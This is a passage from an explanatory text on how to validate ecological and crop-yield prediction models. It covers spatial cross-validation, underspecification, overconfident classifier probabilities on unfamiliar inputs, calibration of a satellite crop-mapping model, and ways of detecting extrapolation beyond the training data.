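| D | 9 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Over all four regions, the RMSE is 3.1 tonnes and R² is 1 − 9.9/6, or −0.65. Only the choice of records to withhold has changed. Withholding one year at a time would not have exposed the failure either, because the model still gets an R² of about 0.83 if regional averages stay the same from year to year.

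### The forests of central Africa

Real models rarely have a column that names the region, but they may not need one. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with forest biomass, the weight of living trees above the ground, in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. Their data came from logging inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They averaged the plots over one-kilometre squares, kept 28,225 squares of stable, well-sampled forest, and trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 inputs describing climate, terrain, soil and reflected light.

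They tested it first with ten random folds, then with 44 spatial clusters, each up to 150 km across, withholding one cluster at a time.

| Test | Typical error (t/ha) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 56.5 | 0.53 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 77.5 | 0.14 |
| Always predicting the training average | 82 | |

The random test suggests that satellites and climate maps explain more than half of the variation in biomass. In the spatial test, the model is barely better than a constant. (Their R² is a squared correlation, which can't go below zero. By the definition used so far, the spatial score would be roughly 1 − (77.5/82)², or 0.11.)

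Ploton and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes with distance from the training data. For one test square at a time, they removed every training square within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no squares removed, about 0.15 when the nearest training square was about 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. Biomass was correlated between squares up to about 120 km apart, so the model's skill extended about as far as that correlation.

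Two more results suggest that the model was reproducing the biomass of nearby training squares. A random forest given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the model at every distance. The 36 inputs together could also locate a square to within about 25 km, close enough to estimate its biomass from nearby squares. A routine check for spatial patterns in the errors would have missed this, because the errors from the random test showed none.

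In the distance test, Ploton and colleagues also discarded any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. The drop to zero therefore happened even though every input was within the training range. Using the model in a new climate would add the problems of extrapolation.

Other maps show similar gaps. A global map of soil nematodes had an R² of 0.86 in a random test, and Ploton and colleagues got 0.80 from the same data using only coordinates as predictors.

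### Which test fits which use?

Developers have several ways of withholding records, and each measures a different ability.

| Test | What the developer withholds | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | Randomly chosen records | Accuracy in gaps between existing records |
| Spatial blocks | All records in one block of land | Accuracy some distance from the data |
| Buffered leave-one-out | One record, and all training records within a set radius | How fast accuracy falls with distance |
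| Leave-one-region-out | A whole region or country | Accuracy in a new region like those withheld |
| Leave-one-year-out | All records from one year | Accuracy in a new season in familiar places |
| Walk-forward | Every year after a cut-off date | Accuracy of next year's forecast |
| Distance-matched folds | Records as far from the training set as the places where the model will be used | Accuracy over one particular map |

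Leave-one-year-out validation lets a model learn from 2020 data when predicting 2015, which no forecaster can do. A walk-forward test avoids this by training the model only on earlier years and adding one year of data at a time.

For a yield model meant for other countries, Adjei recommends leaving out one country at a time, or at least using spatial blocks. That is the right kind of test, but there are seldom many regions to leave out. Adjei had only five, and an average over five countries is weak evidence of how the model will do in a sixth, especially one with a climate unlike all the others.

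### Can spatial tests be too pessimistic?

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that spatial tests can mislead in the opposite direction. They treated a published biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area in the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 grid cells, trained a random forest on them, and compared its real error with each test's estimate. They repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling patterns.

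Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the cells lay on a regular grid or were scattered at random, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The spatial tests overestimated the error in all three patterns, and the buffered test, with a radius of 350 km, was far off every time.

Wadoux and colleagues argue that a spatial test scores a model only on places far from its training data, while most of a well-sampled map lies close to some record. Withholding a block of records can also remove a whole type of environment from the training set, so the test makes the model extrapolate where a model trained on all the records would not have to. They see no way to keep test records independent of the training data without forcing this extrapolation.

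They recommend a probability sample instead, which means drawing new locations at random from the whole mapped area, with known chances of selection, and measuring the outcome there. The average error at those locations is then an unbiased estimate of the average error across the map, whether or not neighbouring places are alike.

The two groups largely agree about clustered data. Both found random cross-validation too optimistic for such data, and the African inventories were clustered in logging concessions with large unsampled stretches between them. They disagree about the accuracy of a map of an area that already has some records. The objection mostly does not apply to a model used in a region with no records, because the model will have to extrapolate there, as it does in a spatial test.

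In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) replied by rerunning the Amazon experiment with more sampling patterns, including one in which all the training data came from outside the area to be mapped. They argue that most uses fall between filling gaps and predicting for a new region, and that a test should be as hard as the intended use.

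One way to do this is to match distances. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, describe the method. The software first measures how far each place on the intended map is from its nearest training record. It then tries many ways of grouping the records into folds, and for each grouping measures how far the withheld records are from the nearest record still in training. It keeps the grouping with the smallest value of

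W = ∫ | F_test(d) − F_use(d) | dd

where *F(d)* is the share of distances shorter than *d*, in the test and in actual use. If half of the map lies more than 200 km from any record, about half of the withheld records should too. For randomly scattered data, the result is close to random cross-validation. For clustered data, it is closer to spatial blocks.

In the rerun, these matched folds gave reliable estimates for every sampling pattern except the new region. There, both they and the spatial blocks reported too small an error. The reason is easy to see with a source region 600 km across and a target 1,500 km away, since no way of dividing the source data can put 1,500 km between two records. Linnenbrink and colleagues found a better match when they counted only the predictions for places similar to the training data, which leaves the unfamiliar places without an estimate. (Linnenbrink and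 Meyer helped to develop the matching method, so they were partly testing their own work.)

So even the stricter tests can underestimate the error in a truly new region. The surest remedy is to test the model on a random sample of fields in the target region, using the approach Wadoux and colleagues propose. The sample need not be large. If the errors follow a bell curve, an RMSE estimated from *n* randomly chosen fields is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2n), or 10% for 50 fields. However, those 50 harvests would all come from a single season, so they would not measure the model's error in other years.

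### High accuracy from knowing the regions

A test on later years removes the leaks from random splitting, but its score can still be hard to interpret. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* compared several kinds of model on maize in 36 countries and wheat in 27, using a walk-forward test over the last five years of each country's data. It measured separate skills, including the correlation between predicted and actual yields across regions in the same year and the correlation across years within the same region.

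The simplest forecast extended each region's past trend, or used its past average if there was no clear trend. The table gives medians for maize over the 36 countries. The normalised RMSE puts countries with different yields on one scale.

| Model | Normalised RMSE | Correlation across regions | Correlation across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 25.4 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
| Random forest | 24.8 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
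| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 24.2 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Transformer (neural network) | 23.0 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| LPJmL (process-based crop model) | 34.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The past trend predicts well which regions are productive, but its forecasts of which years will be good are negatively correlated with actual yields. Some of this negative correlation would appear even if yields varied at random, because a forecast based on past yields tends to rise after a good harvest, and the next harvest is then usually worse. Yet the past trend's overall error is only slightly higher than the random forest's. The transformer had the lowest overall error of the five but less skill across years than the random forest, TabICL or LPJmL.

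Pooled accuracy on maize therefore mostly measures how well a model separates productive regions from unproductive ones. On wheat, the past trend had the same weakness, with correlations of 0.73 across regions and −0.46 across years, but learned models improved on its pooled accuracy by more than they did on maize. LPJmL, which simulates growth from equations for processes such as photosynthesis, had the highest correlation across years on wheat, at 0.34.

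When a model is used in a new country, its knowledge of which regions are productive no longer applies. Correlation across years is a more relevant score because it depends on how the crop responds to weather, although a response learned in one country may not hold in another. In this comparison, the researchers trained a separate model for each country and tested it on later years in the same country, so none of these scores measures transfer.

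The underlying dataset could support such a test. In *CY-Bench*, Paudel, Kallenberg and colleagues put yields, weather, soil and satellite data from dozens of countries into one format. They warn that an evaluation will overstate a model's skill if it ignores the links between records in space and time. The data leave out irrigation, fertiliser, crop varieties and pests, so a model might fail to transfer because it lacks information on one of these.

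### Withholding unusual years

A test on randomly chosen district harvests can miss a model's failures, as German wheat records show. In *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, Baatz (2025) trained random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on winter wheat yields from German districts. Baatz set aside all records from 2004, a high-yield year, and 2018, a low-yield year, as one test set. The second test set was a random tenth of the remaining records from 2000 to 2022.

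R² was generally positive on the random tenth. When that test includes one district's harvest from 2015, the training data include other districts' harvests from that year, so a model can learn whether the year was good or bad. The training data had no harvests from 2004 or 2018, and all four methods had versions whose R² fell below zero for those years. Few models did better than a reference that used only each district's average yield.

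Among the tree-based models, a higher score on the random tenth tended to go with a higher score in the withheld years, but among the neural networks it tended to go with a lower one. Picking the network with the best score on the random tenth would therefore tend to yield a poor one for an unusual year. This pattern may not hold more widely, because it comes from a single-author preprint with only two withheld years, both chosen because they were unusual.

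Baatz also looked at SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. Researchers often use them to check whether a model relies on sensible causes. Even for models that failed in the withheld years, the SHAP values ranked the inputs believably, often with large values for just a few. Researchers therefore still need to test a model under new conditions, even when the explanation of its predictions is plausible.

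### Equal scores, different models

Even a perfectly honest test on source data can't choose between models that differ only outside those data. In the first section, a formula based on temperature and one based on rain both fit the cool, wet farms and the hot, dry ones perfectly. So does any mixture

prediction = w × (temperature formula) + (1 − w) × (rain formula)

Every value of *w* gives an R² of 1 in a random test. But on a hot, wet farm, the mixture predicts 8 − 5*w* tonnes, which is 3 tonnes for *w* = 1 and 8 for *w* = 0. If a computer fits such a model by starting from random weights and adjusting them step by step, *w* depends partly on the starting weights, and you can't tell from the score which value it reached.

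D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on withheld records from the same source, even with the same data and the same type of model. They trained models repeatedly, changing only choices that left the ordinary test score the same, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then ran stress tests under conditions that the ordinary test leaves out. Models with equal scores behaved differently in these stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, though none of the experiments involved crops.

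They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between scoring well on the original data and working elsewhere. One of their examples of such a conflict is a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helps in the original data, so any model with the best possible score there must use it, and retraining would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, a sound model may score just as well as a faulty one, and the developer gets one or the other by chance.

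Developers can run similar stress tests on crop models. They can score irrigated and unirrigated fields separately, test on a withheld region, or raise the temperature in one farm's record by 5 °C and check whether the predicted yield changes in a way that an agronomist would accept. Retraining with several random seeds also helps, because wide disagreement about a new farm shows that the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, since several ReLU networks trained on the toy crop could make similar predictions for the farm at 34 °C that are all far too high.

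## Why is a model confident where it is wrong?

Many models give a confidence with each prediction, either as a margin of error or as a probability. This confidence comes from the same records and assumptions as the prediction, so both can be wrong in the same places. In a new climate or region, a model's confidence can therefore stay high where its predictions are wrong, and accuracy tests on source data can't warn of these errors either.

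### A narrow margin around the wrong line

The straight line fitted to the toy crop, on farms between 14 and 22 °C, predicts 23.6 tonnes per hectare at 34 °C, where the true yield is 3.5. Statistics textbooks give a formula for the 95% prediction interval around such a line at a new temperature *x₀*:

ŷ₀ ± t × s × √( 1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

Here *ŷ₀* is the line's prediction, *n* is the number of training farms, *x̄* is their mean temperature, *s* is the typical distance of their yields from the line, and *t* is a multiplier close to 2. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of individual farms around the line. The next term, 1/*n*, accounts for error in the line's height. The last term accounts for error in its slope, which matters more the further *x₀* is from *x̄*.

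With 200 farms spread evenly over the range, *s* is 0.38 tonnes and the sum in the last term is about 1,067. At 34 °C, 16 degrees above the mean, the last term is 256/1,067, or 0.24, and the margin is 0.84 tonnes. The interval therefore runs from about 22.7 to 24.4 tonnes, although the prediction is wrong by 20 tonnes. At the mean of 18 °C the margin is 0.76 tonnes, so it grows by less than 0.1 tonnes over those 16 degrees.

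The formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line with random scatter around it. If that were so, data from 200 farms would determine the slope very precisely, and predictions far from the data would have few other sources of error. The formula has no term for the possibility that yield peaks and then falls. More records even narrow the interval. The margin at 34 °C is about 1.6 tonnes with 20 farms, 0.84 with 200, and 0.75 with an unlimited number.

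These intervals would pass an ordinary check in the source region. Their coverage (the share of farms whose true yields fall inside them) is about 96% between 14 and 22 °C, close to the stated 95%, but it is zero above 22 °C.

A model with the right form can also be much less confident than one with the wrong form. In the earlier case of 100 farms with half a tonne of scatter, the margin at 34 °C is about 1.5 tonnes for the straight line and about 5.4 tonnes for the quadratic. The quadratic's margin is wider because it allows for curvature, and records from only one side of the peak are poor evidence of how much curvature there is. Choosing the model with the narrower margin would therefore mean choosing the straight line, which has the wrong form.

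### How scores become probabilities

A classifier chooses between categories, such as maize, soybean and forest. A neural network for this task usually computes a score *f* for each class, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

where the sum runs over all classes. Only the gaps between scores matter. With two classes, a gap of 0 gives each a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives the leading class 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993.

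Suppose a harvest in the toy crop example counts as good if it exceeds 5 tonnes and poor otherwise. Among the training farms, yields pass 5 tonnes at about 17 °C, so a classifier learns that warmer farms have good harvests. If the gap between its "good" and "poor" scores is *T* − 17, where *T* is the temperature in °C, its confidence in a good harvest is 0.73 at 18 °C, 0.993 at 22 °C and 0.99999996 at 34 °C, where the harvest is actually poor. The classifier is more confident about the 34 °C farm than about any farm it was trained on, because 34 °C is further from the boundary it learned.

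### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every ReLU classifier. Take almost any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α. For some class *k*,

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σ exp(f_r(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, within each of which every score is a linear function of the inputs. Because a straight path can't re-enter a convex region it has left, and there are finitely many regions, a straight path outwards from the origin eventually stays in one. There, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the fastest-rising score and the others keeps growing, so the softmax confidence in that class approaches 1.

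The theorem requires that no two classes' scores have identical slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition for a trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes' scores tie for the fastest rise. The theorem makes no assumption about how the network learned, unlike Xu and colleagues' theorem on straight-line extrapolation. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) illustrates the effect with a small two-class network that is highly confident everywhere except very close to the boundary between the classes.

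A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant, often chosen to make the probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out source data. The gap then grows more slowly as α increases, but it still grows without limit, so the confidence still tends to 1.

Multiplying *x* by α changes every input, but a hotter farm may differ from the training farms only in temperature. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) adapted the result to the case where a single input grows. Confidence again tends to 1, provided that in the outermost region every class score depends on every input and no two scores change at the same rate as the single input grows. Neither version of the theorem shows whether the favoured class is right, or how far an input must move before confidence becomes high.

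Hein and colleagues also prove that a different kind of classifier, the radial basis function network, becomes uncertain far from its training data. It scores a new case by its similarity to the training cases, and far from them its predicted probabilities approach an equal split between the classes, much as a Gaussian process returns to its mean. A classifier's confidence far from its training data therefore depends on the form of its score functions, just as the yield models' predictions did.

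### Why images are a different case

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, usually rescaled to 0 and 1, so an image can't be indefinitely far from the training data. Temperature and rainfall also have practical limits. For such inputs, it matters whether the model becomes overconfident within the possible range.

Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until an image-recognition network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three trained on colour images. Most of the multiplied images had impossible pixel values. When the researchers brought those values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

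Real but unfamiliar pictures gave less extreme results. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had a mean confidence of 0.95 on new pictures of those kinds and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. That 0.80 is far too high, since an even split between the ten classes would be 0.10. But the drop in confidence partly separates the two sets: given one random picture from each, the network was more confident about the familiar one 85% of the time.

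*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) notes that confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, and proposes that this may be because the outputs of some networks drift towards a constant. For a classifier, the constant tends to be close to the share of each class in the training data, which gives low confidence when there are many classes of similar size.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer norm, a common type of normalisation layer, keeps a network's average output within a finite limit for every input. The average is over random starting weights, and the proof assumes infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. If a classifier's scores have such a limit, the gap between them can't grow forever, so the argument that confidence must reach 1 no longer holds. But confidence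 can still be high, since a gap of 5 already gives a confidence of 0.993.

Crop classes also overlap more than the classes in many standard image datasets, since two crops can look much the same from space even in the source region. Low softmax confidence may therefore mean only that the crops are hard to tell apart. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) reports that softmax confidence identifies unfamiliar inputs reasonably well when classes overlap little. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), which examines why softmax confidence can work, concentrates on datasets with little overlap.

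### A crop map from the wrong months

*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) measures both the accuracy and the confidence of a real crop-mapping model. The model is a 600-million-parameter version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, IBM and NASA's model for satellite images. Its developers had adapted it to crop mapping with about 5,000 samples from the United States. It uses three satellite images of a place, taken on different dates, to assign each 30-metre square to one of 13 classes, such as maize, winter wheat, forest or open water.

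The researchers applied the released model, without further training, to 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its maps with existing regional crop maps. Accuracy is the share of squares on which the two maps agree. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's squares that the model labels correctly with the share of squares given that label that belong to the class. Averaging F1 over the classes gives a rare crop as much weight as a large forest.

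| Region | Sites | Mean accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Accuracy was lowest in Europe, but F1 was lower in Canada and South America than in Europe. The choice of classes explains part of the drop in performance. When the researchers merged three pairs of classes that the model often confused, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points in Canada, 11 in South America, 4 in Europe and 2 in the United States. The reference maps also contain errors. The European map's reported accuracy is about 80%, so even a perfect model would not have achieved a perfect score.

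In a second test, Kolluru and colleagues kept the place fixed and changed only the dates of the images. They made two maps for each of eight sites, with the same year and reference map. One used images that followed the local growing season, such as those from 26 February, 31 May and 21 August 2025 at Kearney, Nebraska. The other used images from outside the season. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the in-season map first, then the figure for the off-season map.

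| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.03 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
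| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.06 → 0.19 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Comana, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.19 → 0.42 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Confidence fell at every site, but usually by much less than accuracy. At Kearney, accuracy fell by 0.49 and confidence by 0.09. The model was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.5 on half of the off-season map there. The "other" class grew from under 1% of the area to 39%, with a mean confidence of 0.77, and almost none of those labels were right. The previous version of Prithvi, which was less accurate on average, had a confidence of only 0.46 in the same class.

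The off-season images probably misled the model because they looked like something it had been trained on. A harvested maize field and a fallow field are both bare soil for part of the year, and at Urbana the model wrongly labelled 28% of the area as fallow or idle land. Crops are also easiest to tell apart by how they change over a season. F1 for crop classes fell to between 12 and 19% of its in-season value, while classes such as water and forest kept 66 to 93%. The model had no input for the date, so it couldn't distinguish bare soil in January from bare soil in July. The date is another unrecorded condition, and confidence calculated from the recorded inputs can't reflect it.

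Kolluru and colleagues infer that much of the decline in accuracy across continents comes from badly timed images rather than the change of place. The paired test shows that timing can lower accuracy by that much, but not how much of Europe's decline it explains. Even with in-season images, accuracy was only 0.56 at Thizy and 0.43 at Comana.

### What calibration error measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the squares with a confidence of 0.8 have the correct label. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence (Kolluru and colleagues used 15) and take

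ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b |

where *n_b* is the number of predictions in the bin and *N* is the total. If 100 squares all have a confidence of 0.9 and 60 of them are right, the error is 0.3. At Kearney it rose from 0.004 to 0.401 off-season, which equals the gap between the mean confidence of 0.760 and the accuracy of 0.359. An exact match like this means that the model was overconfident in practically every bin.

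A map can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. The off-season map of Thizy was right only 53% of the time, but its mean confidence was 0.56, so users could have seen that it was unreliable. Moving a model to another country doesn't always make it overconfident. The in-season maps of Santa Maria, Thizy and Rainy River, all outside the United States, also had calibration errors of 0.06 or less. Of the four foreign sites in the paired test, only Comana had a badly overconfident in-season map.

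Calculating the calibration error requires knowing the right answers, so a map user can't use it to detect overconfidence in a region with no reference data. A developer could measure it on source data, but Kearney's in-season calibration error was close to zero and didn't indicate the off-season error.

### Did the entropy give a warning?

Kolluru and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with randomly chosen units switched off. They ran the model 20 times for each map, averaged the class probabilities *p_k* for each square, and calculated the entropy

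H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all 13 are equally likely. It rose off-season at all eight sites, including Thizy, where accuracy barely changed. The researchers conclude that entropy reflected a shift that ordinary confidence did not, and they recommend Monte Carlo dropout or ensembles (sets of separately trained models) where the timing of the images may be wrong.

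Their table supports a weaker conclusion. Ordinary confidence also moved in the right direction at all eight sites. Someone mapping a new region normally has only one map, with no in-season map of the same place for comparison. Kearney's off-season map had an entropy of 0.76, lower than six of the eight in-season maps, so any entropy threshold that rejected it would also have rejected those six. Across all 64 pairings of an in-season map with an off-season map, the off-season map had higher entropy in 50 and lower confidence in 48, so by this measure entropy was hardly better than ordinary confidence.

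The difference may be small because the released model has dropout only in its final part. Labels from single random runs agreed with the ordinary ones on 98.2 to 99.6% of squares, so the averaged probabilities may also have been close to the ordinary ones. Entropy of this kind also measures total uncertainty, as Ulmer and Cinà point out, so it includes confusion between similar crops as well as epistemic uncertainty. The test doesn't rule out Monte Carlo dropout in general, because a model with dropout throughout might have given a stronger signal.

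### Models that are wrong together

Several models may give similar predictions for a new farm because they share an error, so their agreement alone is not a good reason to trust them. Suppose five ReLU networks, trained on the toy crop from different random starts, predict 14.6, 15.0, 15.3, 15.9 and 16.4 tonnes at 34 °C. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 0.7 tonnes, but their average is 11.9 tonnes too high, because each network extends the rising trend at the edge of the same data in a nearly straight line.

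For squared error, statisticians split the expected error of a retrained model into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions

The middle term is the square of the bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many retrained models. In this example, the noise is 0, the squared bias is about 142 and the variance is about 0.5. Disagreement between the networks reflects only the variance, which is less than half a percent of the total error.

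Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue on these grounds that common estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete". These estimates usually measure how much predictions vary between plausible versions of a model. They can't include the bias, because calculating it requires the true relation. Bias can also end up in the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The toy crop's training records contain no noise, for example, so the 0.38 tonnes of scatter in the interval formula comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a curve. This scatter, which the formula treats as noise, accounts for about 80% of the variance behind the interval at 34 °C.

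The paper's example is a curve that changes rapidly at one end, where there is almost no noise, and slowly at the other, where there is a lot. An ensemble of networks smoothed over the rapid changes, modeled the resulting errors as noise, and gave low epistemic uncertainty where its average prediction was wrong.

They also argue that an ensemble misses part of the variance because all its members learn from the same dataset. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 fresh datasets and trained networks on each from 10 random starts, and found that the ensemble's estimate was too low. Resampling the existing records helps only partly, since the resampled data still come from the same range. For the toy crop, resampling farms between 14 and 22 °C could not produce one at 34 °C.

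It is less clear how far this argument applies to a model in a new region. The example lies within the range of the training data, where large errors in the records raise the noise level that the networks learn to predict. The total margin can then be wide enough even if the model attributes it to the wrong source. There are no records at 34 °C, so there are no errors to widen the margin. Bias is therefore likely to do more harm outside that range than in the example. Jiménez and colleagues don't test this, and they list a shift between training and test data as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty.

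An ensemble misses only the error that its members share, so members with different assumptions can reveal more. The five kinds of model fitted to the toy crop predict between 3.5 and 23.6 tonnes at 34 °C, a clear sign that the records don't determine the yield at that temperature. But all five predictions would be too high for a crop whose yield fell more steeply after the peak. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating such estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, and their advice therefore applies even to a varied ensemble.

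In classifiers, disagreement may also stop growing with distance. Ulmer and Cinà prove that, as one input increases, the usual uncertainty measures for ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout settle at a fixed level, under conditions much like those of the confidence theorem. If each network in an ensemble becomes practically certain of one class, the level depends on how the votes split. Ten classifiers trained on the toy crop would probably all learn that warmer farms have good harvests, so they would predict a good harvest at 34 °C with almost no disagreement. The result is weaker for ensembles whose members are trained to differ. In a small test with artificial data, such an ensemble didn't show the large areas of constant uncertainty that the other methods did.

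Existing crop studies give only indirect evidence of how often models share errors in a new region. Chakravarty's seven versions of the GNN-RNN had similar RMSEs on soybean in the Prairie Gateway, all larger than the lasso's. This is consistent with a shared fault, but two models can have the same RMSE and be wrong in different counties or in opposite directions. Comparing the seven versions' errors county by county would show whether they were wrong in the same way.

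## How can one tell that a new place lies outside the training data?

An agronomist can check whether a model's training data cover a new farm by comparing the farm's recorded inputs with those of the training farms. This is more direct than relying on the model's own confidence, which is a poor guide to coverage. The comparison needs no harvest from the new farm, so the agronomist can make it before anyone plants.

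### Checking each input's range

The multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), which ecologists developed for maps of where species could live, turns the range check from the first section into a score. For a new value *p* above the training range, the score is

100 × (max − p) / (max − min)

and for a value below the range it is 100 × (p − min) / (max − min). Both are negative, and their size is the overshoot as a percentage of the training range. A value within the range scores between 0 and 100, with the highest scores near the training median. The MESS value of a place is the lowest score among its inputs. For the maize model trained on farms between 14 and 20 °C, the farm at 29 °C scores 100 × (20 − 29) / 6, or −150.

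The check becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows, because the lowest score determines the result. With 200 training records, a new record from the same source has about a 1% chance of falling outside the training range of a given input. With seven independent inputs, the chance that at least one is out of range is about 7%. With 300, as in a model that uses daily temperature and rainfall, it is about 95%. Daily weather is correlated, which lowers the 95% figure, but a range check still works best on a short list of inputs that matter to the crop.

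The check also does not account for how much the model uses each input. In the study of a Mexican mountain plant by Garibay-Castro and colleagues, rainfall in the coldest quarter made up 0.06% of the total contribution of all inputs to the model. A map cell where only that input was out of range still counted as climatically novel.

### New combinations of familiar values

ExDet (extrapolation detection) also checks combinations of inputs. Documentation from the Open Source Geospatial Foundation describes two types of novelty. Type 1 means that at least one input is outside its range. ExDet scores Type 1 novelty much like MESS does, but it adds up how far each input falls outside its range instead of using only the worst one. Type 2 means that every input is within its range but the combination is unusual.

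For type 2, ExDet uses the Mahalanobis distance *D*, which measures how far a place is from the training average while allowing for how the inputs vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here *x* lists the new place's inputs, *μ* lists the training averages, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which holds each input's variance and each pair's covariance. ExDet divides *D²* by the largest *D²* of any training record. In Bouchet's software for the method, a result below 0 means an input is out of range, 0 to 1 means familiar conditions, and above 1 means a new combination. The software also reports which input contributes most.

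With two inputs, the formula is short enough to work by hand. If *z₁* and *z₂* are their distances from average in standard deviations, and *r* is their correlation, then

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose hot training farms are usually dry, and temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.9. A hot, dry farm at *z* = (1.5, −1.5) has a *D²* of 2.4. A hot, wet farm at (1.5, 1.5) is equally far from average on each input, but its *D²* is 45. If the most unusual training farm has a *D²* of 9, ExDet gives 0.3 for the first farm and 5 for the second.

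Distance from the average can't reveal a gap in the middle of the data. The mild farm in the first section lies in such a gap, halfway between the cool, wet group and the hot, dry one, yet its *D²* is zero, which marks it as the most familiar place possible.

### The area of applicability, step by step

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space*, instead measure the distance to the nearest training record, which exposes such gaps. They give more weight to the inputs the model relies on. Six invented maize farms can illustrate the method.

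| Training farm | Temperature (°C) | Rainfall (mm) | Scaled and weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 750 | −3, 0.5 |
| B | 17 | 550 | −1, −1.5 |
| C | 18 | 850 | 0, 1.5 |
| D | 18 | 700 | 0, 0 |
| E | 19 | 650 | 1, −0.5 |
| F | 21 | 700 | 3, 0 |

1. Standardise each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here these are 18 and 2 °C for temperature, and 700 and 100 mm for rainfall, so farm A becomes (−1.5, 0.5).
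2. Multiply each input by its importance in the model. Meyer and Pebesma measure importance by how much the model's error grows when they shuffle that input's values. If temperature has an importance of 2 and rainfall 1, farm A moves to (−3, 0.5).
3. Find the straight-line distance from the new place to the nearest training farm in these units.
4. Divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training farms, which is 2.93 here. The result is the dissimilarity index. It is 0 for a place identical to a training farm, and above 1 for a place further from its nearest training farm than training farms are from each other on average.
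5. Calculate the same index for every training farm, but measure to the nearest farm in a different cross-validation fold. Discard outliers, meaning values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile. The largest remaining value is the threshold.

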